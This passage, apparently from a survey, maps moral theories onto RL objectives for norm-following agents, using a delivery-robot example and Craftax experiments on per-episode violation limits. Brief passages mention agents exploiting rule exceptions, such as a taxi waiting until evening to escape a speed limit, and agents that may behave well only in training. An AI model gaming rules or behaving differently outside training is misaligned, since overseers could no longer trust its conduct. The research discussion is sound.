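Lee-Stronach points out that more than one formal model can fit the same moral theory. Someone who would never sacrifice a life to prevent headaches, however many, hasn't said whether to accept a one-in-a-million chance of death to prevent them. Giving expected deaths strict priority over headaches is one way to extend the judgement to risky cases, but there are others.

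Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, extend absolutism to risky choices using ordinary expected utility. Martin Smith illustrates how this can work with headaches and deaths. The first headache has a disutility of 1, and each further headache adds half as much as the one before, so the total never reaches 2. If a death has a disutility of 2, no number of headaches is as bad. If a death has a disutility of 2,000, it is still worse than any number of headaches, but a risk of death below 1 in 1,000 could be better than a large enough number of them.

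For the robot, the designer could limit the value of each delivery to 10 points and set the penalty weight at 1,000. No delivery could then justify a certain violation, or even a 1% risk of one, which carries an expected penalty of 10 points. The long route's 0.1% risk carries an expected penalty of 1 point and the delivery earns 5, so the robot takes the road. The weights produce a threshold without a separate rule, and risks below it still count in full.

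According to Martin Smith, the drawback is that this values some people's wellbeing more than others', because each further headache counts for less. The robot's designer faces a similar problem when choosing what the limit covers. If a limit of 10 points covers a whole year, each delivery adds less than the one before. The robot stops driving once another delivery would add less than 1 point, so customers who order in December might get nothing.

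Huemer would drop strict priority. If an action that is sure to violate a norm has a reason of weight $W$ against it, an action that violates the norm with probability $p$ has a reason of weight $pW$ against it. This is the same calculation as applying a penalty of weight $W$ to the expected number of violations. $W$ can be so large that only extreme circumstances outweigh it, but a large enough reward always can.

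### What a learner could use

A learner that estimates expected violation counts could implement several of these replies:

| Reply | Can the learner use it? | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore small risks at each decision | Yes, with a filter on the norm's Q-value | The risks add up over a run |
| Limit the risk of a whole series | Yes, approximately, with a violation budget | Somebody has to define the series |
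| Limit the risk to each person | Only with a separate count for each person | The robot can spread the risk by choosing its victims at random |
| Ignore abnormal events | Only with a model of what is normal | The designer has to supply the model |
| Limit the value of the task | Yes, with a running total of task reward in the state if the limit covers many steps | Later benefits count for less |
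| Multiply the weight by the probability | Yes, with an ordinary penalty weight | Enough reward outweighs a violation |

Absolutists can also prohibit only intended harm, arguing that people know their own intentions. Huemer replies that the question of risk remains, because someone may intentionally harm a person who has, say, a 5% chance of being innocent. This defense is even less suited to a violation count, which records what happened and not what the agent intended.

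The last two replies in the table seem the most practical for the robot. Under a finite penalty, 1,000 risks of 0.001 add up to one expected violation, so small risks can't disappear through rounding. The softened metric that Neufeld and colleagues propose as a remedy works similarly.

### Counts, chances and worst episodes

A designer could also give priority to something other than the expected count. The chance of any violation is one candidate. Another is the average count in the worst tenth of episodes, which researchers call a conditional value at risk. Suppose the robot's violations follow one of two patterns over 1,000 deliveries:

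| Pattern | Expected count | Chance of any violation | Average in worst 10% | Average in worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One violation in each of 100 deliveries | 0.1 | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Ten violations in each of 10 deliveries | 0.1 | 1% | 1 | 10 |

The two patterns have the same expected count. The second has a lower chance of any violation, while the first has a lower average count over the worst 1% of episodes. The average over the worst 10% is the same for both, because all the violations fall within that tenth under either pattern. Whenever violations occur in fewer than a tenth of episodes, this average is ten times the expected count. For a norm that the robot seldom violates, the designer has to look at a much smaller fraction of episodes, and needs many more episodes to measure the average.

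Under strict priority, the robot stays at the depot whichever of these measures the designer uses, because staying has no violations and so beats the long route on all of them. The robot would leave only if the measure ignored rare events. For example, 99.9% of deliveries by the long route have no violations, so the 99th percentile of violations is zero for both the long route and staying at the depot. But that measure would also ignore how many violations the robot committed in the worst 1% of deliveries.

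### Averages over episodes and limits within them

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested whether an agent can keep to a limit in each episode, as opposed to on average. Their agents played Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers resources and develops technology. The researchers added three norms, which they trained and tested separately:

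- No Killing forbids killing passive creatures such as cows. The agent can grow plants for food instead.
- Sustainability allows eight units of wood per episode and counts every further unit as a violation.
- Proportional Force forbids killing a hostile creature that was more than five tiles away.

They compared four training methods: a fixed penalty that in some versions ended the episode after one or more violations, a weighted sum with a range of weights, a Lagrange multiplier with a budget for the average episode, and a utility for each episode. The last of these is

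$$u(R,v)=\sigma\left(12\,(k+0.5-v)\right)R-c\,v$$

Here $R$ is the game reward for the episode, $v$ is the number of violations, $k$ is the number allowed and $c$ is a small penalty for each violation. The function $\sigma$ is close to 1 when its input is well above zero and close to 0 when it is well below. With $k=1$, $c=1$ and a game reward of 34, an episode is worth 34 with no violations, 32.9 with one and −1.9 with two, because the second violation removes nearly all of the game reward.

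The result depends on whether the designer applies the utility before or after averaging:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[u(R,v)\right]\quad\text{or}\quad u\left(\mathbb{E}[R],\,\mathbb{E}[v]\right)$$

Suppose an agent earns a task reward of 34 in every episode but commits no violations in half of them and two in the other half. It averages one violation per episode, and the utility calculated from these averages is 32.9, but its average utility per episode is about 16. Singh and colleagues trained agents to maximise average utility per episode. The agent could observe its running totals, and its reward at each step was the change in the utility of those totals.

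The average reward and the average violation count can't show which of these objectives an agent was trained on. Both depend only on how often the agent takes each action in each state. If $\rho^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ during an episode, and $n(s,a)$ is the expected number of violations each time, then

$$N(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\rho^{\pi}(s,a)\,n(s,a)$$

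The task value has the same form. In the earlier example with the hedge and the lawn, the robot crosses the lawn equally often whether it crosses only if the hedge is intact or tosses a coin. The two policies therefore have the same averages. Only the distribution over deliveries shows that the coin toss sometimes leads to two violations.

The experimental results were consistent with this. An agent without a norm had an average return of 37.1 and killed a passive creature in 95% of No Killing episodes. All four methods could bring killing close to zero, but doing so lowered average return by 5 to 6 points. The methods made similar trade-offs between average return and average violations. The next table compares three agents with fairly similar returns. The results come from three training runs for each method and about 2,400 test episodes.

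| Method | Average return | Any killing | More than one killing | Average in worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for each episode, one killing allowed | 34.2 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrange multiplier, average budget of 0.5 | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum, weight 0.1 | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The agent with a limit for each episode kept to that limit best. It also saw running totals, so Singh and colleagues gave the same totals to agents that used a weighted sum, to check whether this information explained the result. One of these agents averaged 1.12 killings in its worst tenth of episodes, close to the 1.18 of an agent with a similar return but no totals. This is good evidence that the objective made the difference, rather than the totals.

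The size of the difference is less clear. The agent with the weighted sum killed almost twice as often per step as the agent with a limit for each episode, so some of its bad episodes reflect a higher average rather than how it spread its violations across episodes. Singh and colleagues think the comparison favors the weighted sum because that agent had a higher return, but agents with higher returns generally killed more. The agent with the Lagrange multiplier is the fairer comparison, and the gap there is small. It was larger in Sustainability, where 10% of episodes had more than one violation with the utility and 55% did with the multiplier. That evidence is weaker because one training run collapsed and the agents had little incentive to use their allowance.

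Allowing more killings did not raise the average return, which was 34.15 with a limit of one, 34.00 with a limit of two and 33.24 with a limit of four. Over the same limits, the average number of killings in the worst tenth of episodes rose from 1.04 to 1.50 and then 2.10. In Proportional Force, even the agent without a norm almost never committed a violation, so the test could not distinguish between the methods.

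Singh and colleagues also trained a neural network to imitate a hand-written utility from pairs of episodes. In Proportional Force, no episode in the training data had more than one violation. At a game reward of 40, the network scored an episode with three violations at −21.9 and an episode with one violation at −26.2, so it ranked the worse episode higher.

The per-episode utility does not paralyse the robot, even in its strictest version, which allows no violations and gives a penalty of 10 for each. A clean delivery by the long route is worth about 5, and one with a violation about −10. With a 0.1% chance of a violation, the average is still close to 5, so the robot leaves the depot. But good episodes can still make up for bad ones, and the robot would accept another percentage point of risk for about 0.15 points of extra reward. Singh and colleagues overstate their case when they claim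 that their objective removes such compensation between episodes. It stops an agent from meeting its violation limit only on average, but the agent still maximises an average of utilities.

They argue that the distribution matters because good conduct in one episode doesn't undo harm in another. This is true, but good episodes don't cancel harm in an expected count of violations either, since no episode can have fewer than zero. If every death matters equally, the agent with the Lagrange multiplier did slightly better in No Killing, where it killed about 0.5 creatures per episode, compared with about 0.56 for the agent with a limit for each episode.

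A limit for each episode makes more sense when harm gets worse as it accumulates in one place. Cutting ten trees in one small wood may destroy it, while ten woods could each lose a tree and recover. The expected number of violations is a better measure when each violation does the same harm wherever it occurs. The probability of any violation is better when a single one would be catastrophic. For the delivery robot, the designer also has to decide what counts as an episode. A limit of one violation per episode allows a hundred violations in a hundred deliveries if each delivery is an episode, but only one a month if an episode is a month of deliveries.

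## Whether moral duties should always outrank other goals

A strict ranking can go wrong even when the delivery robot knows exactly what each action will lead to. Suppose its only norm is to stay off the lawn, and it is carrying a defibrillator to someone whose heart has stopped. Only the route across the lawn is fast enough. The designer has set the task reward for this delivery at 10,000, compared with 5 for an ordinary parcel, but the robot still takes the road because a strict ranking puts the norm above any amount of reward.

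A task reward can include a person's life, although the word "task" suggests something morally neutral, such as a company's revenue. A norm can also be trivial. The designer could rank urgent deliveries, such as the medicine, above protecting the lawn, but would have to foresee every benefit that should outrank a norm. Philosophers disagree about whether any duty deserves strict priority. Each of their main positions resembles a formal objective, though none matches exactly.

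### Absolute prohibitions

Consequentialist theories judge choices only by their results, while deontological theories hold that some choices are wrong however good their results. Larry Alexander and Michael Moore, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, illustrate the difference with a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one for his organs. If the killing has no further effects, a consequentialist has to approve of it. Most people think it is wrong, and an absolute prohibition on killing innocent people explains why. Kant thought such prohibitions hold even when obeying them would be disastrous, writing that it is "better the whole people should perish" than that injustice be done.

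Absolutists can also question whether harms add up. John Taurek argued that when two people suffer, each suffers only their own harm, so nobody suffers twice as much as one person would alone. On this view, a million deaths are not a million times as bad as one, which weakens the argument that a catastrophe justifies breaking a prohibition. But if harms never add up, there is no reason to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most deontologists reject Taurek's conclusion that we have no stronger duty to save the many than the few.

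An absolute prohibition resembles ranking a norm strictly above the task, since no amount of task reward justifies a violation under either. But many absolutists care about how the agent was involved in an event, which a count of violations does not record. They forbid causing a death, but for a good enough purpose they may permit failing to prevent one, redirecting a threat from many people to a few, or hastening a death that was already imminent. A norm reward would need a causal account of each event to apply these distinctions.

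An agent that knew the distinctions could also exploit them, for example by arranging to allow a harm that it is forbidden to cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "avoision" and treats it as a defect in any ethical system that permits it. Alcaraz's taxi did much the same when it waited until evening to qualify for an exception to the speed limit.

### Rights as side constraints

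In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick treated rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do to another person, rather than as goals to promote. According to Essential Scholars (2022), he thought using someone as a means to other people's ends fails to respect them as a separate person with only one life.

The closest formal counterpart removes actions before the agent compares rewards:

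$$A_{\text{ok}}(s)=\{a\in A(s):\ a\text{ violates no constraint in state }s\}$$

The agent then maximises task reward using only the remaining actions. Neufeld's supervisor worked this way when it blocked actions during the Pac-Man test games. This design does not count violations, so the agent has no total to minimise.

A side constraint and a strict ranking can require different actions when other agents are about to break the norm. Suppose two other robots are heading for the lawn, and the delivery robot can stop them only by driving onto the grass itself. If the norm reward covers every robot's violations, driving onto the grass means one violation and staying off it means two, so a strict ranking makes the robot drive onto the grass. Nozick called a theory that minimizes total violations in this way a "utilitarianism of rights". A side constraint forbids the robot from driving onto the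 grass, and so does a ranking that counts only the robot's own violations.

Scheffler (1985) examines why agent-centred restrictions seem paradoxical. They sometimes forbid an agent to commit a violation even when doing so would minimise the total number of violations of the same restriction and have no other morally relevant effect. If violations are bad, it is hard to see why an agent should refuse to prevent several by committing one. A deontologist can reply that a duty is a requirement on each agent's own actions, not a goal of minimising violations overall.

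Removing actions also has a practical weakness. If the robot is in the middle of the lawn, every action leaves it on the grass for at least one more step, so the filter removes them all. A ranking would still select the shortest way off.

### Breaking a norm once to avoid breaking it twice

Counting only the robot's own violations doesn't settle conflicts within a single run. If crossing the lawn once today lets the robot fetch a gate key that saves it from having to cross twice tomorrow, a robot that minimises its undiscounted violation count will cross today. All the violations are the robot's own, so deontologists need a separate account of this case.

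*Deontic Constraints are Maximizing Rules* (Hammerton, 2020) compares four rules that all forbid breaking a promise to stop other people from breaking theirs. The rules differ in two cases where Sylvia has made similar promises to Asha, Beth and César and can't keep all three. In the first, all the promises are due now, and she can keep either the one to César or the other two. In the second, the promise to César is due now and the others are due next week. She can keep the other two if she breaks her promise to César, but will break both if she keeps it. The last column of the table gives the closest formal objective to each rule.

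| Rule | All due now | One due now, two next week | Closest formal objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never break a promise | Every option is wrong | Every option is wrong | Remove actions that break promises |
| Never break a promise if you are able to keep them all | No verdict | No verdict | The same, but lift the filter if no action remains |
| Minimise your own promise-breaking overall | Break one | Break one now | Minimise the undiscounted count |
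| At each moment, minimise your promise-breaking at that moment | Break one | Break two next week | Minimise the count with a norm discount factor of 0 |

The match for the first rule is imperfect. A filter that checks one action at a time doesn't detect the second conflict until next week, when no permissible action is left.

Deontologists disagree about whether a person may violate someone's rights to prevent herself from committing more violations later. Johnson (2019), in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, argues that constraints are relative to a time as well as to an agent, so a person may not kill someone now even to prevent herself from killing five people later. Steuwer, in *Constraints, You, and Your Victims*, also denies that we may minimise our own rights violations, and bases the prohibition on the agent's relation to each would-be victim. Cote (2021), in *A Diachronic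 Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations*, argues that widely accepted requirements of consistency in choice imply a duty to commit fewer violations overall.

Hammerton favours minimising violations because the first two rules give no useful advice when promises conflict. If Sylvia could also break all three promises, the first rule would condemn that option no more than the others, and the second would not condemn it at all. The formal versions have the same problem. An agent whose filter removes every action has none left to choose, and one whose filter lifts in that case may break all three promises for an extra point of task reward. The designer could add a backup rule to minimise violations in conflicts, but Hammerton replies that minimising already gives the right verdict in the other cases, so the original rule would be redundant.

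Followers of Taurek would instead let chance decide. Someone who can rescue either one person or ten others might toss a coin, or hold a lottery that gives the one a 1/11 chance of rescue and the ten a 10/11 chance. An agent that minimises an expected count never needs a lottery, so to give it a reason to hold one, the objective would have to include each person's chance of rescue.

The fourth rule is also incomplete, because it covers only the present moment. If Sylvia could do something easy today to avoid breaking a promise tomorrow, she should, but the rule doesn't require it. Similarly, with a norm discount factor of 0, the robot would drive into a dead end whose only exit is across the grass. Minimising the total count of violations gives the robot a reason to avoid the dead end and Sylvia a reason not to make promises she can't keep.

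The case for minimising violations is convincing in the examples about promises and lawns. It is weaker for killing, because killing one person to prevent more killings can use that person as a means, whereas breaking a promise to César doesn't use him as a means to keep the other promises. Hammerton says that his argument extends to every constraint, but his main cases deliberately leave out this factor, which is central to Nozick's objection.

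### Rawls's priority of liberty

John Rawls gave the best-known philosophical defence of a ranked list, which applies to the institutions of a society. The first of his two principles of justice gives everyone equal basic liberties, such as freedom of speech. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged most and everyone has a fair chance at the positions that carry them. Rawls gave the first principle "lexical" priority over the second, so a government may not take away a basic liberty to make people richer.

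According to *Lexical priority* (2015), one purpose of Rawls's theory was to replace the intuitive balancing of values with a systematic method that was not utilitarian. This is the strongest argument for a ranking in politics, because officials who balance values by intuition can always claim that prosperity matters more this time. In a lecture on the Tanner Lectures website (2024), Rawls responded to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart by rewording the first principle, but he kept its priority.

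That priority has conditions. Pomona College's *Rawls's Principles of Justice* allows restrictions on liberty only for the sake of liberty. A less extensive liberty must strengthen the whole system of liberties that everyone shares, and an unequal liberty must be acceptable to those who have less of it. Rawls also limited the ranking to reasonably favourable social conditions. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he added that a top-ranked principle must make limited demands that people can meet, because otherwise the lower principles never take effect. Neufeld's ranking agent illustrates this problem in the larger Pac-Man maze.

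This position looks the most like lexicographic reinforcement learning. The first condition fits well because the liberties can trade off against one another inside the top objective, as long as the total improves. The second condition doesn't fit, because a violation count doesn't measure what the people affected could accept. Rawls's argument also concerns a few basic liberties in the design of a whole society, so it doesn't support ranking an arbitrary norm, such as staying off a lawn, above everything else.

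### Duties without a fixed ranking

W. D. Ross argued in the 1930s that duties such as keeping promises and helping others are only "prima facie" duties. Each counts for or against an action, but when they conflict, the agent ought to follow whichever is weightier in that case. This gives a sensible answer in the defibrillator case, where the duty to save a life outweighs the duty to stay off the lawn.

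A formal version could score each action as

$$\sum_i w_i(s,a)\,D_i(s,a)$$

where $D_i$ is 1 if the action fulfils duty $i$, −1 if it breaks the duty and 0 otherwise. The weights have to depend on the situation, because fixed weights would turn Ross's view into linear scalarization. But weights that can vary freely are able to justify any choice, so the formula is useless until someone supplies the judgement behind them.

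According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the view that duties can be outweighed may collapse into consequentialism, depending on whether a duty can be outweighed by any good consequence, only by consequences above a certain size, or only by another duty. The last version resembles the design of Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum-cleaning robot, which weighed its norms against one another and ranked all of them above the task. The weights were fixed, however, so an interruption carried the same penalty whether the human was talking to a friend or to an ambulance service.

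### Duties that yield when enough is at stake

Michael Moore defends threshold deontology. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000) describes this as the view that some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm, but become permissible, and perhaps required, once the benefit is great enough. Averting a horror counts for more toward that threshold than making comfortable people better off. For example, torturing one innocent person to save two others is wrong, but torturing one to save a thousand may not be. The view agrees with most people that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save others, and that torture may be permissible to find a hidden nuclear bomb. Neither absolutism nor simple consequentialism matches both judgments.

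Moore's threshold is the amount of harm at which a duty gives way, and it may be the same for every duty or rise with the seriousness of the wrong. In thresholded Q-learning, the threshold is instead the level of compliance above which further improvement stops counting.

A penalty weight comes closer to threshold deontology, but it lets any kind of gain justify a violation. With a weight of 5,000 and a reward of 5 per parcel, 1,001 extra parcels would justify a violation that a threshold deontologist would permit only to prevent a disaster. A designer who wanted Moore's view would have to measure averted harm separately and weigh only that against the norm.

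Alexander objects that any threshold is arbitrary. If saving a thousand lives justifies torture, it is hard to say why saving 900 does not. He also describes a strange incentive just below the threshold. Suppose an agent may kill one innocent person only if this saves at least 1,000 others, and 999 are in danger. If the agent draws one more person into danger, it may kill the innocent person and save all 1,000, so one person dies instead of 999.

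A penalty weight removes this incentive. Suppose each death subtracts 1 from the agent's score and killing someone subtracts a further 998.5. With 999 people in danger, the agent scores −999 if it lets them die and −999.5 if it kills someone to save them, so it doesn't kill. With 1,000 in danger, it kills and scores −999.5, which is worse than the −999 it could have scored by not endangering the extra person. The exact weight can still be criticized as arbitrary.

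Moore (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, replies that whether thresholds are ad hoc depends on a more basic issue in deontology. One natural defence is that duties differ in stringency, so the threshold lies wherever the duty to prevent the disaster becomes more stringent than the duty it conflicts with. The difficulty of finding that point doesn't show that it is arbitrary. This defence is reasonable, but it gives a designer no number to use. The designer may not need an exact one, though a moral theory also has to cover cases close to the threshold. In the earlier example with a small risk on the road, a very wide range of penalty weights led to the same route.

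In *Constitutional Proportionality and Moral Deontology*, Spector (2021) classes balancing and thresholds as scalar ways to settle conflicts between rights, and derogation and hierarchy as nonscalar. Balancing and thresholds translate fairly naturally into weights, and hierarchy translates into a ranking. Derogation, if it means that one norm suspends another, is closer to the exceptions in Neufeld's defeasible logic.

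### Judging by consequences alone

Consequentialists see no need for a threshold, because they would compare outcomes from the start. Their best argument is that a duty to make the world worse seems irrational. If the comparison covers everything that matters, including fear, broken trust and bad precedents, it is hard to see a reason to choose the worse outcome.

This position seems to fit ordinary reinforcement learning with a single reward, but the reward would have to measure everyone's good. A delivery company's task reward measures what the company wants. Subtracting a penalty for damaged grass produces a compromise between the company and its neighbours, which may be far from the best result overall.

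A consequentialist can also count violations as bad in themselves, so penalizing a robot for breaking a norm is compatible with consequentialism. But consequentialists generally hold that a bad outcome is equally bad whoever brings it about. A norm reward that covers only the robot's own violations departs from this, and extending it to everyone's violations amounts to the utilitarianism of rights.

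### What rewards may leave out

Dargasz objects to teaching ethics through rewards at all, because it requires that numbers attached to changes in the world can capture everything that matters morally. Philosophers dispute whether every ethical theory can take this form. Rewards also settle moral conflicts implicitly, without giving the designer direct control over the outcome. For example, whether an agent pushes one person off a bridge to save several others depends on which choice earns more total reward.

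The reason-based agent in the bridge experiments instead has rules that link facts to obligations. For example, if someone is in the water, the agent has an obligation to rescue them. During training, a "moral judge" corrects the agent case by case, pointing out a reason it missed or ranked wrongly. People can then inspect the reasons behind an action to judge whether they justify it. The agent also derives the same obligations whenever the morally relevant facts are the same.

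But this agent's ranking ignores probabilities, which rewards take into account. Dargasz placed the agent 1,000 times in a dilemma where someone was drowning and another person blocked the bridge. A collision had a 50% chance of pushing that person into the water. When the person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the agent pushed 456 people off the bridge and rescued someone 761 times. When the chance of drowning rose to 30%, it still pushed 450 people off but made only 413 rescues. Dargasz defends the ranking by arguing that the judge did not know the probabilities, but concedes that such results may strengthen people's objections to it.

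Dargasz also questions whether duties should always come before the task. In one test, a person was stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning, and a slightly longer route to them passed the delivery point. Both the reason-based agent and the agent with an embedded ethical reward went straight to the person. Dargasz thinks delivering the package on the way would probably have been permissible, though not morally best.

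Every method that maximises a moral objective first can be criticised for making compulsory the good deeds that deontologists usually regard as going beyond duty. If an agent ranks a reward for praiseworthy actions above its task, it has to do every such deed, including minor ones such as picking up litter.

Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, argue from virtue ethics, which puts character first. In their view, rules fail in unclear or changing situations, and a single reward hides moral trade-offs and encourages agents to exploit it. They argue that both approaches also leave out stable dispositions, such as honesty, that persist when incentives change. They propose testing for these dispositions by reversing an agent's incentives or replacing its partners to see whether its behaviour lasts.

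One method they discuss adds a pull towards a model of virtuous behaviour:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda L$$

Here $R$ is the total reward, $L$ is the average squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and those of the model, and $\lambda$ is the weight on that difference. In a small role-playing simulation by other researchers, raising $\lambda$ made the agent choose the honest action more often. But the formula is still a task reward minus a weighted penalty. Ghasemi and Crowley leave open whether virtue-based methods can avoid reducing all ethical guidance to a single number.

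Supporters of multi-objective methods can reply that the agent only needs to behave correctly. The grass survives equally well whether the robot avoids it out of virtue, for a good reason or to escape a reward of −1. This reply is sound as long as the agent behaves correctly wherever people use it, but critics worry that an agent trained on rewards may behave well only under training conditions.

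An experiment by Dargasz gives each side some support. After training, Dargasz moved the spot where people fell into the water. The embedded agent had rescued people in all 877 test episodes where somebody needed it, but after the change it earned only 61 rescue rewards in 791 such episodes. The reason-based agent dropped from 536 rescues in 537 episodes to 99 in 396. It still recognised the obligation, but its rescue network kept sending it to the old spot. Retraining that one network restored its performance, whereas the embedded agent would have needed a new ethical weight and complete retraining. Explicit reasons made the agent easier to repair but did not ensure that it acted correctly in the new setting. The virtue-based proposal is a research agenda and has no experiments of its own.

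### A moral theory or a safeguard

Someone can reject absolute duties and still want a robot to rank norms strictly above its task. Some consequentialists judge rules by their results and individual acts by the rules. They could favour a strict rule for a robot that often misjudges when breaking it would do good. Conversely, an absolutist might reject a lexicographic learner because it would kill one person now to avoid killing two later.

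*No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it* raises the related question of how we should feel about rights violations that have the best results, and introduces "quiet" and "robust" deontology as rival answers. A robot's designer has to face this question because they decide how another agent will act. Believing that the robot has a duty doesn't settle whether the designer should want it to comply in every case. Distrust of the robot's judgement can settle that, but whether to distrust it depends more on evidence about the robot than on moral theory.

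Suppose one delivery in 1,000 is a real emergency, and the robot mistakes 2% of ordinary deliveries for emergencies. If the robot may break a norm in an emergency, it will do so rightly once and wrongly about 20 times per 1,000 deliveries. Saving a life justifies 20 needless trips across the lawn. But 20 needless collisions with pedestrians would be a disaster, so a strict rule against driving into them is better, even if breaking it would very occasionally be right.

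Ghasemi and Crowley sketch a system that makes a similar division. A "deontic guard" first removes actions that break non-negotiable constraints, and a learned component then chooses between a virtue-based policy and one that pursues the best outcomes. The norm about pedestrians belongs in the guard, but the norm about the lawn belongs outside it, so that the need for a defibrillator can outweigh protecting the grass.
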